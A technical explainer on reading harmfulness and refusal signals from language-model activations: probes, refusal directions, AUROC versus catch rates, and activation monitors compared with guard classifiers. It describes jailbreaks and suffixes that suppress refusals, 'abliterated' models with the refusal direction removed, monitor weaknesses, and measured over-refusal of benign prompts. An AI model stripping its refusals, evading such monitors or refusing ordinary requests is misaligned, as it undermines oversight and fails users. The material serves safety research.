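# Observing when a language model recognises harmful content, and measuring safety-related activations

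## What can be observed in a forward pass

A large language model converts a prompt into lists of numbers, transforms them through a stack of layers, and computes a score for every word or word fragment that could come next. One run from prompt to scores is a forward pass, and the intermediate lists are the model's activations. Anyone who has the model's weights can record them. Safety researchers record activations for requests the model should refuse and requests it should answer, then look for the point in the computation where the activations for the two groups begin to differ.

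Such findings are often summarised by saying that the model "recognises" harmful content. This can mean that an observer could tell from the activations that the request is harmful, that the activations have begun to make a refusal more likely, or that the model refused. Any one of these can be true without the others.

### One prompt, followed through the layers

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives "how to kill the lights in my room" as an example of a harmless instruction. The software first splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model looks up a starting vector for each. In a chat model, the request is always surrounded by a chat template, a set of fixed tokens that mark where the user's turn ends and the model's turn begins. The last instruction token, here "room", is therefore usually not the last prompt token,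 which belongs to the template and comes just before the reply.

Each token has a residual stream, a running vector that starts as the token's own entry and grows by addition. Every layer adds to it twice. Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, write the update for token $t$ at layer $\ell$ as

$$x_\ell^{\text{attn}}(t) = x_\ell(t) + a_\ell(t), \qquad x_{\ell+1}(t) = x_\ell^{\text{attn}}(t) + m_\ell(t).$$

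Here $a_\ell$ is the output of the attention component and $m_\ell$ is the output of the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), a small feed-forward network. Only attention moves information between tokens. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes how attention draws on the vectors of the current token and all earlier ones, while the MLP works on the current token alone. Both components only add to the vector, so the final vector is the starting vector plus all the updates. Researchers can therefore ask how much a single component contributed.

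After the last layer, the model multiplies each vector by an output matrix, a step called unembedding. This produces one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a further function turns the scores into probabilities. Only the scores at the last prompt token determine the first token of the reply. The model then appends that token to the text and computes the next one in the same way. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* that the last position is also the only one with access to the entire input. In a chat prompt, though, every position from the last instruction token onwards has access to the whole request.

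Each activation belongs to one token and one layer. *MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) draws the computation as a grid with one column per token and one row per layer. Gemma-3-4B-it, a small open chat model, has 34 layers and vectors of 2,560 numbers, so a 20-token prompt fills 680 cells with about 1.7 million numbers. Locating where the model recognises harm means identifying cells in this grid.

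Information in the grid flows only up and to the right, because attention cannot draw on later tokens. The request about the lights and "how to kill the man in my room" are identical up to and including "the", so their activations up to that point are also identical at every layer. The activations can first differ at "lights" and "man", so no classifier could distinguish the two requests using the activations at "kill".

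### Three events behind one phrase

Harmfulness is readable at a given layer and token position if a classifier can separate harmful requests from harmless ones using only the activations there. This depends on both the activations and the classifier, and it doesn't show whether any later layer uses the difference.

Evidence for refusal is a different quantity, and Weng and colleagues give it a formula. They convert a residual-stream vector $h$ into next-token scores $z(h)$ with the model's own output layer, pick a set $R$ of tokens that typically open refusals and a set $C$ that open compliant answers, and compute

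$$\text{RES}(h) = \log \sum_{r \in R} e^{z_r(h)} - \log \sum_{c \in C} e^{z_c(h)}.$$

A value of zero means that the two sets carry equal weight, and a value of 2.3 means that the refusal tokens carry ten times as much. The change in this score across a component's update shows how much refusal evidence the component added. The change can be negative, so one layer may add evidence that a later layer cancels. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) shows the same event more literally by plotting, layer by layer, when refusal words such as "sorry" and "cannot" become the leading prediction for ten harmful prompts that ended in refusals.

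Refusal itself is a property of the output text, and researchers often detect it by searching the reply for stock phrases. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) count a reply as a refusal if it contains a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". They also use a separate classifier to detect harmful content, because a reply without these phrases may still be harmless or incoherent.

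For the request about the man, one would expect the activations to differ from those of harmless requests, refusal words to score higher, and the model to decline. If the user wraps the request in a jailbreak, wording designed to get past the model's refusal training, a classifier might still identify the request as harmful, while the refusal words never score high enough to stop the model from answering. For the question about the lights, the activations may closely resemble those of harmless requests, yet the word "kill" may raise the score of an apology enough that the model declines to explain a light switch. The model may also answer that question correctly while the classifier wrongly flags it as harmful, having learned to react to violent vocabulary.

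*XSTest* (2023) tests such lookalikes with ten types of safe prompt that share vocabulary with unsafe ones, including figures of speech ("kill time") and harmless targets ("kill weeds"). *SafeDepth* (2026), a paper on skipping layers to save computation, reports that unmodified Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 4.4% of the safe XSTest prompts and unmodified Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 4.0%. The two models differed more on WildJailbreak, a set built around jailbreak tactics. Qwen gave unsafe answers to 52% of the harmful prompts and refused none of the benign ones, while Llama gave unsafe answers to 8% and refused 22% of the benign ones. These rates count only the third event, so they don't show whether a model that answers harmful prompts has activations that fail to separate them from benign ones, or activations that separate them without producing a refusal.

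*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) sorts prompts into four groups by whether the prompt is harmful and whether the model refused it. The test set has 50 prompts in each group. The harmful prompts that the model answered and the benign prompts that it refused are the informative ones, because in the other two groups harmfulness and refusal go together, so any signal that tracks one also appears to track the other.

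### Tools for reading and intervening

The basic tool for reading activations is the probe, a small classifier trained on them to predict a label. It usually multiplies each number in the activation by a learned weight, sums the products, and converts the total into a probability. A simpler method, the difference of means, subtracts the average activation for one group of prompts from the average for another and uses the resulting vector as a direction.

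Given a direction, a researcher can score a new activation by its projection, the length of the activation's component along that direction. Cosine similarity depends only on the angle between the activation and the direction, not on the activation's length. In two dimensions, an activation of (3, 4) has a projection of 3 on the horizontal axis and a cosine similarity of 0.6 with it. Doubling the activation to (6, 8) doubles the projection but leaves the cosine similarity at 0.6. Researchers can also use cosine similarity to compare two directions. A value of 1 means the directions are the same, and 0 means they are perpendicular.

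The logit lens needs no training. It applies the model's final normalisation and output matrix to an activation from an earlier layer, as though the model had stopped there, to list the words that activation would favour.

Zahedi and colleagues warn that such readings can pick up words that play no part in the computation and miss words that do. They demonstrate the first error with questions that need an intermediate step, such as the capital of the state containing Dallas. The state is readable at the city's token from as early as layer 7, and swapping it for another state there can redirect the answer 92–98% of the time. The state is also readable at the answer position, but the model does not use it there.

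Kulumba and colleagues give an example of the second error. They studied an 8-billion-parameter model trained to switch its output from English to French in response to a Latin phrase. Their language probes classify the activations as English through much of the middle and later layers, yet corrupting the last position at any layer prevents the switch. Corrupting that position also damages the model's general abilities, so the test is imprecise, but it does show that a probe's failure to detect something is weak evidence that it is absent.

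Only an intervention can establish whether a signal affects the output, and there are three basic kinds. In steering, the researcher adds a direction to the activations during a run and observes how the reply changes. Ablation removes either the part of an activation that lies along a direction or the contribution of a whole component. Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with the matching activation from another.

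Kulumba and colleagues describe patching as three passes. A clean pass includes the Latin trigger, and the researchers store its activations. A corrupt pass replaces the trigger with noise, and the output reverts to English. The patched pass repeats the corrupt one with a single stored activation put back. If $LD$ is the model's preference for French over English words, then

$$\text{recovery} = 100 \times \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupt}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupt}}}.$$

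Restoring the final layer's MLP output recovered about 62% of the effect, three times as much as the next component.

Patching can also show by which layer information has passed from one token to later ones. Zahedi and colleagues gave Gemma a prompt asking for the capital of Russia and replaced the activation at "Russia" with the one from the same prompt about Japan. Doing this at layers up to 21 changed the answer to Tokyo. From layer 22 the answer stayed Moscow, because the activations at later tokens already contained information about the country.

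Researchers commonly use two scores to measure how well a harmfulness reading separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. AUROC is convenient because it requires no threshold, but it can make a reading look somewhat better than it would be in a working monitor, which needs a threshold and receives mostly harmless traffic. TPR at 1% FPR (true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate) is the share of harmful prompts caught when the threshold is set to flag 1% of harmless prompts. This share can be low even when AUROC is high. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.95 corresponds to catching only half of the harmful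 prompts at that threshold, and an AUROC of 0.90 to catching about 30%.

### From representation engineering to the refusal direction

Much of this toolkit entered safety research through *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023). They proposed studying a model from the top down, analysing patterns across whole activations rather than single neurons or circuits. Their programme included both reading a concept from the activations and changing the activations to control behaviour. They stated that reading alone shows only a correlation, and that a causal claim requires manipulating the activity and observing the effect.

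Zou and colleagues used 64 harmful and 64 benign instructions to extract a direction in Vicuna-13B, an open chat model, that classified held-out instructions as harmful or benign with over 90% accuracy. They then added two kinds of jailbreak to the instructions. A manual instruction about how to begin the reply got past the model's refusals about half the time, and an adversarial suffix, an optimised string of near-nonsense, nearly always did. Accuracy stayed above 90% with both, so Zou and colleagues inferred that the model has a consistent internal concept of harmfulness that survives the attack, and that it must comply for some reason other than mistaking the request for a harmless one.

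They also had some causal support. Amplifying the harmfulness reading, whichever way it already pointed, raised the refusal rate for harmful requests from 65% to 84% under the manual jailbreak and from 16% to 83% under the suffix, while the model still followed more than 90% of benign instructions. So intervening on this direction can influence refusal, but the experiment does not establish that the unmodified model relies on it in the same way.

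The following year, Arditi and colleagues found a single direction with a strong causal effect on refusal in each of 13 open chat models, from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Removing it largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones, such as a question about the benefits of yoga. They concluded that a single direction mediates refusal, but noted that it might represent "harm" or "danger". Their method could hardly distinguish these possibilities, because they estimated the direction by contrasting harmful with harmless instructions, and the models refused nearly all of the harmful ones and answered nearly all of the harmless ones. Zhao and colleagues report that later papers often assumed that the refusal direction encodes harmfulness and that removing it makes the model represent the request as harmless.

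Early results suggested that models might represent harmfulness and refusal separately. When Arditi and colleagues attached an adversarial suffix to harmful instructions in a small Qwen model, the activation at the last prompt token lost most of its similarity to the refusal direction and came to resemble that of a harmless request. Zou and colleagues' harmfulness reading had barely changed under the same type of attack. The two results do not strictly conflict, because the models and suffixes differed and Arditi and colleagues tested only one suffix, but both would be expected if one direction tracked the request and the other the coming reply. Later work did separate harmfulness from refusal. Zhao and colleagues found a distinct direction for each, and *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) and *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) report near-perpendicular signals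 in newer models, with cosines of 0.16 and at most 0.10 respectively.

The description of refusal as a single direction has also needed qualification. Joad and colleagues computed refusal directions for 11 sets of prompts, ranging from crime and hate speech to questions too incomplete to answer, and found that the cosine similarity between directions was typically only 0.4 to 0.6. Yet whichever direction they steered along, refusals of harmful and benign prompts rose in much the same proportion. The choice of direction mostly changed the style of the refusal, such as whether the model cited a policy or asked for missing details.

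## Building a harmfulness reading from activations

A harmfulness reading is a score computed from a prompt's activations that should be higher for harmful prompts than for harmless ones. To build one, most researchers collect labelled prompts, record activations, reduce each prompt's activations to a single vector, fit a direction, choose a layer, set a threshold, and test the result on prompts from other sources, in that order. Early choices, such as which tokens to read, can greatly change the direction.

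### The procedure

Harmful prompts usually come from a published collection such as AdvBench, which has 520 direct harmful instructions, and harmless ones from a general instruction set such as Alpaca. A few hundred prompts are often enough. *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction* (Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues, 2026) uses 250 safe and 250 unsafe prompts to fit a direction and another 100 to choose the layer. It fits a separate direction for each domain because domains differ in what counts as unsafe. The probes reached F1 scores (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) above 0.90 in finance, regulation and law, but only about 0.75 on social media, where the risks vary more in wording and intent.

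The two groups should differ in the property of interest and in as little else as possible. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, train a deception probe on pairs of conversations that are identical except for a system prompt telling the model to be honest or deceptive. They record activations only over the assistant's words. If they included the system prompt, the probe could succeed by detecting the word "deceptive".

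The researcher then runs each prompt through the model and stores the residual stream at every layer. Most methods need one vector per prompt, so the next choice is how to pool the tokens' vectors. One option is to keep only the last token's vector. Others are to average over all tokens, or to take the maximum of each coordinate across tokens. Some probes score every token and then pool the scores instead. An attention probe learns how much weight each token should get. In its simplest form, following *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), it computes

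$$f = \frac{\sum_j e^{q \cdot y_j}\,(v \cdot y_j)}{\sum_j e^{q \cdot y_j}},$$

where $y_j$ is the activation of token $j$ after a small network has processed it, $v$ is a learned vector that scores the token, and $q$ is a learned vector that sets its weight.

The best way to combine activations across tokens depends on the task. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, looked for conversations in which the model's output could have serious real-world consequences. Last-token probes did consistently badly, while attention probes and averages did best, probably because the stakes often depend on the whole conversation. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) reports the reverse for compliance detection in 20 domains. Reading the last token gave a mean AUROC of 0.952, compared with 0.885 for taking the maximum and 0.853 for averaging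 over all tokens.

With one vector $x$ per prompt, the simplest way to fit a direction is the difference of means. If $\mu_+$ is the mean activation of the harmful prompts and $\mu_-$ that of the harmless ones, the direction and the score are

$$w = \frac{\mu_+ - \mu_-}{\lVert \mu_+ - \mu_- \rVert}, \qquad s(x) = w \cdot x.$$

This requires no training, but it ignores how widely the activations spread within each group. Linear discriminant analysis, which Ermellino and colleagues use to compare layers, accounts for this spread by giving less weight to directions along which prompts with the same label vary a lot.

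Logistic regression, the usual probe, instead learns a weight vector $w$ and an offset $b$:

$$p(x) = \sigma(w \cdot x + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

With labels $y_i = 1$ for harmful prompts and $y_i = 0$ for harmless ones, training minimises

$$-\sum_i \Big[ y_i \log p(x_i) + (1 - y_i) \log\big(1 - p(x_i)\big) \Big] + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2 .$$

The last term penalises large weights. Without it, the weights would grow forever whenever some direction separates the training prompts perfectly. Such a direction nearly always exists when there are a few hundred prompts and thousands of coordinates, so perfect separation of the training prompts means very little.

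Bajwa and Poesio compared the two methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Logistic regression was better at detecting deception and high-stakes situations, while the difference of means was better at steering the model towards them. For sycophancy, where the model defers to a user's false belief, the pattern reversed.

It is also possible to optimise AUROC itself, as Llorente-Saguer (2026) does in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*. AUROC rests on counting correctly ordered pairs of prompts, and a count changes in jumps, so an optimiser has no slope to follow. The soft version replaces each yes-or-no comparison with a sigmoid:

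$$\hat{U}(w) = \frac{1}{n_+ n_-} \sum_{i=1}^{n_+} \sum_{j=1}^{n_-} \sigma\big(w \cdot (x_i^+ - x_j^-)\big).$$

With 100 prompts in each class, the sum covers 10,000 pairs. The search starts at the difference of means, takes up to 300 small uphill steps, and rescales $w$ to length 1 after each.

To choose a layer, the researcher repeats the fit at every layer and keeps the one with the highest AUROC on a validation set. The validation prompts must be separate from the test prompts, or the test score will partly reflect a layer that did well by chance. McKenzie and colleagues used a similar method, cross-validation, to choose layer 31 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B. The layer chosen for detection may not suit steering, since Bajwa and Poesio found that the best layer for steering can come well before it.

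Turning scores into decisions requires a threshold, such as the midpoint between the two group means or the value that only 1% of harmless prompts exceed. Bajwa and Poesio point out that a threshold doesn't carry over from one fitting method to another, or from the training data to a new dataset. The choice of threshold also determines how useful the reading looks. The best probe of McKenzie and colleagues had a mean AUROC above 0.95 on their development datasets, but on the test sets it caught only 43% of high-stakes cases at a 1% false positive rate. They suggest using such probes as a first filter at false positive rates of 20–40%, with a model that uses more compute checking the flagged cases.

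The final test should include datasets that were not used to fit the direction or choose the layer. A held-out portion of the same dataset has the same quirks, so a probe that has learned a quirk will still pass.

### A two-dimensional example

Suppose activations had only two coordinates. Two harmful prompts have activations (3, 1) and (5, 1), and two harmless ones have (1, 0) and (1, 2). The means are (4, 1) and (1, 1). Their difference is (3, 0), which normalises to the direction (1, 0), so projecting onto it returns the first coordinate. The group means project to 4 and 1, and the midpoint is 2.5. A new prompt at (3.2, 5) projects to 3.2, which is above the midpoint, so it counts as harmful.

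Its second coordinate, 5, is well outside the training data's range of 0 to 2. The projection does not account for this, so the score does not show that the prompt is unlike anything used to build the reading.

The other methods find the same direction here but can set a different threshold. Logistic regression with a very light penalty puts its boundary close to 2, halfway between the nearest harmful and harmless examples, so it would flag a prompt at 2.2 that the midpoint rule would not. The ordinary AUROC is perfect because both harmful prompts score above both harmless ones. The soft version is about 0.93 because it also increases as the gaps between scores widen.

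Now suppose that every harmful training prompt ends in a full stop, no harmless one does, and a full stop adds 4 to the second coordinate. The harmful activations become (3, 5) and (5, 5), the difference of means becomes (3, 4), and the direction becomes (0.6, 0.8). The midpoint moves to 3.9, which still separates the training prompts perfectly. But a harmless prompt at (1, 1) that gains a full stop moves to (1, 5) and scores 4.6, so the reading flags it. A harmful prompt without a full stop, at (4, 1), scores 3.2, so the reading misses it.

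The standard datasets have this problem. Every AdvBench prompt that Llorente-Saguer used ended in punctuation, but only 0.1% of the Alpaca prompts did, and a classifier that checked only for final punctuation separated the two sets with an AUROC above 0.99. Llorente-Saguer therefore removed final punctuation from every prompt before recording activations. A study that pairs these datasets without this step could report near-perfect detection of harmful intent when its classifier has only detected punctuation.

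### Twelve small models

With that confound removed, Llorente-Saguer tested 12 models of 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters, three from each of the Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5, Llama-3.2 and Gemma-3 families: a base model, which has only learned to predict text, an instruction-tuned model, and an "abliterated" model. Community developers make abliterated models by removing the refusal direction described by Arditi and colleagues from an instruction-tuned model's weights, so that the model largely stops refusing.

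The directions came from 100 AdvBench and 100 Alpaca prompts, and the choice of layer used another 50 of each. The evaluation used the remaining prompts from these sources plus three sources not used in fitting: HarmBench and JailbreakBench, which also contain harmful requests, and XSTest's safe prompts, which resemble harmful ones. Base models have no chat template, so the main analysis used the bare text of each prompt and took the maximum of each coordinate across its tokens.

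The direction from soft AUROC optimisation reached a mean AUROC of 0.982 across the 12 models, compared with 0.975 for the difference of means. At a 1% false positive rate, the optimised direction caught 79.7% of harmful prompts and the difference of means caught 70.6%, so a gap of 0.007 in AUROC corresponded to 9 percentage points of missed prompts. In instruction-tuned Qwen2.5, the optimised direction raised the catch rate from 65% to 83%, because under the difference of means a few harmless prompts had scored high enough to push the threshold into the range of the harmful ones. In instruction-tuned Llama-3.2, the two methods performed identically.

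Random directions averaged an AUROC of about 0.64 and reached 0.74 in one model, partly because Llorente-Saguer flipped the sign of any unsupervised score whose AUROC fell below 0.5. The random directions' catch rates at 1% false positives never exceeded 8%, so this measure separates useful directions from useless ones much more sharply than AUROC does.

The catch rate also fell on prompts from unfamiliar sources. With Alpaca as the harmless set, the optimised direction caught 87% of the held-out AdvBench prompts, 65% of those from JailbreakBench and 60% of those from HarmBench, while AUROC stayed above 0.96 for all three. These figures somewhat overstate how well a working monitor would perform, because the thresholds were set using the evaluation data. They are also imprecise, because the full evaluation has only 750 harmless prompts. A 1% false positive rate therefore means seven or eight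 false alarms, and the threshold depends on those few prompts. For abliterated Qwen2.5, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate runs from 46% to 84%.

Removing refusal barely affected the reading. The paper reports a difference in AUROC of no more than 0.003 between abliterated and instruction-tuned models, although its per-model results show a fall of 0.007 for Qwen2.5, from 0.988 to 0.981. An observer can therefore read harmfulness from a model that no longer refuses, which fits the separation of harmfulness and refusal reported by Zhao and colleagues.

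The base models did about as well, with AUROCs between 0.970 and 0.987. They had not gone through the training that produces refusals, so the separation doesn't depend on that training. Learning to predict text can by itself lead a model to represent a request for bomb-making instructions differently from a request for a recipe. A high AUROC in a safety-trained model is therefore poor evidence that safety training taught the model to recognise harm.

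A direction that detects harmfulness in one version of a model may not work as well in another. In three model families, the base model's direction worked on the instruction-tuned model with a loss of at most 0.010 AUROC. In Gemma-3, the two models' directions were 73 degrees apart, and using the base direction on the instruction-tuned model reduced AUROC from 0.979 to 0.922 and the catch rate from 75% to 17.5%. A new direction fitted on the tuned model worked well, so the information was still present, but along a different direction. Llorente-Saguer doesn't know why Gemma-3 differs. Anyone who monitors a model with a fixed direction would need to test it again after further training, preferably at a low false positive rate, because an AUROC of 0.92 would not look alarming.

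Llorente-Saguer also ran dedicated safety classifiers on the same prompts, along with Latent Guard, an activation probe from Zhao and colleagues.

| Detector | Type | AUROC | Caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 7B classifier | 0.998 | 99.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8B classifier | 0.994 | 93.2% |
| Optimised direction (mean of 12 models) | probe | 0.982 | 79.7% |
| Latent Guard | probe | 0.959 | 57.6% |
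| ShieldGemma | 9B classifier | 0.939 | 30.4% |

The two best classifiers clearly beat the probe. ShieldGemma's low figure comes mainly from XSTest. With Alpaca as the harmless set, it caught 80–95% of harmful prompts, depending on their source, but with XSTest it caught only 15–31%. The probe's main advantage is speed. If the model is already processing the prompt, the reading adds about 4 milliseconds, while the classifiers need a separate run of 50 to 90 milliseconds, though these times were measured on different hardware.

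The models in the main analysis are very small by current standards. Llorente-Saguer repeated the work on Qwen3.5 models of up to 9 billion parameters and also found AUROCs of 0.98 to 0.99, but those models all belong to one family. All the prompts are single-turn, in English and cleanly written, with no jailbreaks or adversarial suffixes. The paper is by a single independent researcher, so replication by another group would be valuable.

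### Two directions from one layer

In the same study, the harmfulness direction depended on how the activations were pooled. For the four instruction-tuned models, Llorente-Saguer wrapped the prompts in the chat template and pooled the activations both by taking the maximum of each coordinate over the request's tokens and by taking the vector at the last prompt token. At the same layer, the two resulting directions were about 73 degrees apart on average, a cosine similarity of about 0.3. This angle is unrelated to the one between the Gemma-3 models. Both directions separated harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly, with mean AUROCs of 0.990 and 0.991.

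The fitting methods also differed, with one direction coming from soft AUROC optimisation and the other from a difference of means. But in the main analysis these methods gave directions only 9 degrees apart on average, so most of the gap must come from the pooling.

For example, suppose a harmful request has two tokens with activations (5, 0) and (1, 2), and the last token of the template has (0, 3). A harmless request has tokens with (1, 0) and (0, 1), and its last template token has (0, 1). Taking the maximum of each coordinate over the request tokens gives (5, 2) for the harmful prompt and (1, 1) for the harmless one, a difference of (4, 1). The difference at the last template token is (0, 2). These two directions are 76 degrees apart, although both come from the same two runs of the model at the same layer and both separate the two prompts.

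The vector (5, 2) also does not occur at any token. Taking the maximum of each coordinate separately combines values from different activations, and a longer prompt has more tokens that could supply a large value. The last-token vector is a real activation, but it comes from the position where the model is about to start its reply. Zhao and colleagues found that refusal is clearest there, and that harmfulness is clearest at the end of the user's text. The last-token direction is computed in the same way as the refusal direction of Arditi and colleagues. Arditi and colleagues then chose among candidate directions by their effect on refusals, while Llorente-Saguer chose the layer by AUROC. Either direction may mix harmfulness with the upcoming refusal.

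To check how far the two directions overlap, Llorente-Saguer subtracted the last-token direction from the stored activations, without intervening on the model, and fitted a new direction to what remained. AUROC changed by at most 0.020 with maximum pooling, but fell by 0.19 to 0.40 with last-token pooling. The last-token direction therefore accounts for very little of what the maximum-pooling reading picks up.

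The paper also concludes that each reading is concentrated along its own direction. Removing the difference of means from the maximum-pooled activations of bare prompts left the refitted direction with a mean AUROC of only 0.598. This part of the argument is weaker, because removing the difference of means makes the averages of the two groups identical on the fitting prompts. In the earlier two-dimensional example, removing the first coordinate leaves the harmful prompts at 1 and 1 and the harmless ones at 0 and 2. Both groups average 1, and the AUROC is 0.5. A similar drop would occur even if several other directions had separated the groups well beforehand, so it doesn't show that only one direction carried the information.

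Llorente-Saguer leaves open whether the two pooling methods measure one underlying feature in different ways or two separate features. Either way, a harmfulness direction is specific to a pooling method, prompt format, layer and dataset. Two papers may report different directions because their findings about the model conflict, or only because they used activations from different tokens. These details matter as much as the model's name when comparing results across papers.

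### Reading many layers at once

Each reading so far uses a single layer. *LLM Safety From Within* (Jiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents SIREN, a detector that combines information from every layer of a model without changing the model. SIREN treats each coordinate of a layer's activations as a "neuron" and works in two stages.

The first stage selects neurons. For each layer, SIREN averages the activations over all tokens and trains a logistic regression probe on the result. The probe is penalised on the sum of its absolute weights, which pushes many weights to exactly zero. SIREN then expresses each weight's size as a share of the layer's total, ranks the neurons by share, and keeps the smallest set whose shares add up to more than a threshold $\eta$. If four neurons had shares of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, a threshold of 0.6 would keep the first two. In Llama-3.2-1B, a threshold of 0.6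 keeps 571 of 32,706 neurons, and 0.9 keeps 4,214.

The second stage weights the layers. If $f_l$ is the F1 score of layer $l$'s probe on validation data, the layer's weight is

$$\alpha_l = \frac{f_l - f_{\min}}{f_{\max} - f_{\min}}.$$

The best layer gets a weight of 1 and the worst gets 0. If three layers scored 0.70, 0.75 and 0.79, their weights would be 0, 0.56 and 1. SIREN multiplies the selected activations by these weights, joins them into one vector, and passes it to a small neural network that classifies the text as harmful or safe.

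Jiao and colleagues compared this with reading single layers in Qwen3-4B. The best single-layer probes were in the middle of the model, with an average F1 of about 79%, and outperformed the last layer. Combining layers added about 8 points, though some of this gain may come from SIREN's final classifier, which is nonlinear, unlike the single-layer probes. Weighting the layers instead of treating them equally added 1.3 points in each of the two models tested. Most of that came from the OpenAI Moderation benchmark, where the gains were 3.8 and 4.5 points. The published gains on the other benchmarks were around 1 point or less.

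The middle layers' advantage over the last is also plausible because the last layers prepare the scores for the next token, so much of what the model has represented about the request may be harder to read there. A detector that relies on the last layer alone therefore discards useful information.

SIREN also outperformed guard models built from the same underlying models. Guard models are language models fine-tuned to classify harmful text. SIREN's average F1 on seven benchmarks ranged from 85.6% to 86.7%, compared with 70.7% to 83.4% for the guard models. For Qwen3-4B, SIREN required training 14 million parameters, while the corresponding guard model required fine-tuning all 4 billion. But SIREN was trained on the training portions of the same seven benchmarks, which gave it direct access to each benchmark's criteria for harm. A fairer test used reasoning traces that SIREN had not been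 trained on, and it still outperformed the guard models, by an average of 11.2 points for the 8B-size models. None of these figures is a catch rate at a low false positive rate, so they can't be compared with Llorente-Saguer's results.

Jiao and colleagues call the selected coordinates "safety neurons", but the method selects them for their usefulness to a probe. When several neurons carry the same information, this kind of penalty tends to keep one and drop the others, regardless of which the model relies on. The selection also made little difference to average F1, which was 84.9% for Qwen3-0.6B and 85.7% for Llama-3.2-1B with every neuron included, compared with 85.6% and 85.8% at the best thresholds.

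## Which prompt token carries harmfulness and which carries refusal

The two directions that Llorente-Saguer found 73 degrees apart came from the same prompts, read at different tokens. In July 2025, Zhao and colleagues had already compared the last instruction token with the last prompt token in three open chat models, Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B. Only template tokens, which are the same for every prompt, separate the two positions.

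They first found that removing the template tokens that follow the request lowered the refusal rate for AdvBench instructions from 100% to 85% in Llama 2, from 96% to 59% in Llama 3 and from 98% to 81% in Qwen2. From this, they hypothesised that harmfulness is present in the activations by the end of the request, while much of the refusal signal forms only in the template tokens.

Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, repeated this step on 18 models and found a simpler explanation for most of the drop in refusals. Without the template, the models often produced incoherent text, which a search for refusal phrases counts as an answer. In Llama-3-8B, the number of harmful prompts counted as answered rose from 39 to 226, but the share of these that the model actually complied with fell from 88% to 10%. The hypothesis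 therefore needs evidence from the activations.

### Prompts where harmfulness and refusal disagree

As in the four groups of Joad and colleagues, the informative prompts are harmful requests that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused. If the activations group by harmfulness, an answered harmful request should fall near the refused harmful requests, and a refused harmless request near the answered harmless ones. If they group by refusal, the answered harmful request should fall near the answered harmless requests, and the refused harmless request near the refused harmful ones.

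Such mismatches are rare in the usual datasets, because the models refuse nearly everything in AdvBench and JailbreakBench. Zhao and colleagues therefore also took harmful requests from SORRY-Bench, which covers 44 types of unsafe request, including some that models often answer. The refused harmless requests came from XSTest. Llama 3, for example, refused to explain how to "strangle options to maximise my money" (a strangle is an options trade) or to help a user "sever my employment with a company".

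At each layer $\ell$ and each of the two positions, the researchers averaged the activations of the refused harmful requests to get a centre $\mu_{\text{RH}}^\ell$, and those of the answered harmless requests to get $\mu_{\text{AH}}^\ell$. They then scored each mismatched request by its activation $h^\ell$:

$$s^\ell(h^\ell) = \cos(h^\ell, \mu_{\text{RH}}^\ell) - \cos(h^\ell, \mu_{\text{AH}}^\ell).$$

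An activation with a cosine similarity of 0.70 to the first centre and 0.64 to the second scores 0.06, so it counts as closer to the refused harmful requests. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that zero is a natural cutoff but may not be the best one.

At the last instruction token, the mismatches grouped by harmfulness in all three models. On average, harmful requests that the model answered were closer to the centre of the refused harmful requests, and harmless requests that it refused were closer to the centre of the answered harmless ones. At the last prompt token, both kinds of mismatch switched sides and grouped by refusal. The switch appeared in early layers in Llama 3 and Qwen2 but only in later layers in Llama 2. The researchers also tested the two tokens before the last instruction token and all the template tokens after it, but only the last instruction token grouped both kinds of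 mismatch by harmfulness in every model.

The evidence from the harmful requests is weaker than it looks. For the last instruction token, the researchers counted a harmful request as answered if the model did not refuse it with the template removed. Removing the template can't change the activation at that token, because attention doesn't draw on later tokens. The model probably refuses many of these requests in normal use, so their activations could lie near the cluster of refused harmful requests even if this position tracked refusal.

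A later experiment in the same paper uses requests that the models answered in their normal format. The score, averaged over layers, was on the harmful side for 94% of these requests in Llama 2, but only 59% in Llama 3 and 55% in Qwen2. The refused harmless requests are better evidence, because between 79% and 100% of them, depending on the model, scored on the harmless side.

### Averaging over layers

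To get one number per prompt, Zhao and colleagues average the cluster score over all $L$ layers:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} s^\ell(h^\ell).$$

They call this the model's belief. The belief in harmfulness, $\Delta_{\text{harmful}}$, compares activations at the last instruction token with the centres for harmful and harmless requests. The belief in refusal, $\Delta_{\text{refuse}}$, compares activations at the last prompt token with the centres for refused and answered requests. In a sample of prompts for Llama 2, the two scores mostly rose together. However, harmless requests that the model refused had low harmfulness scores, and many harmful requests that it answered still had positive ones.

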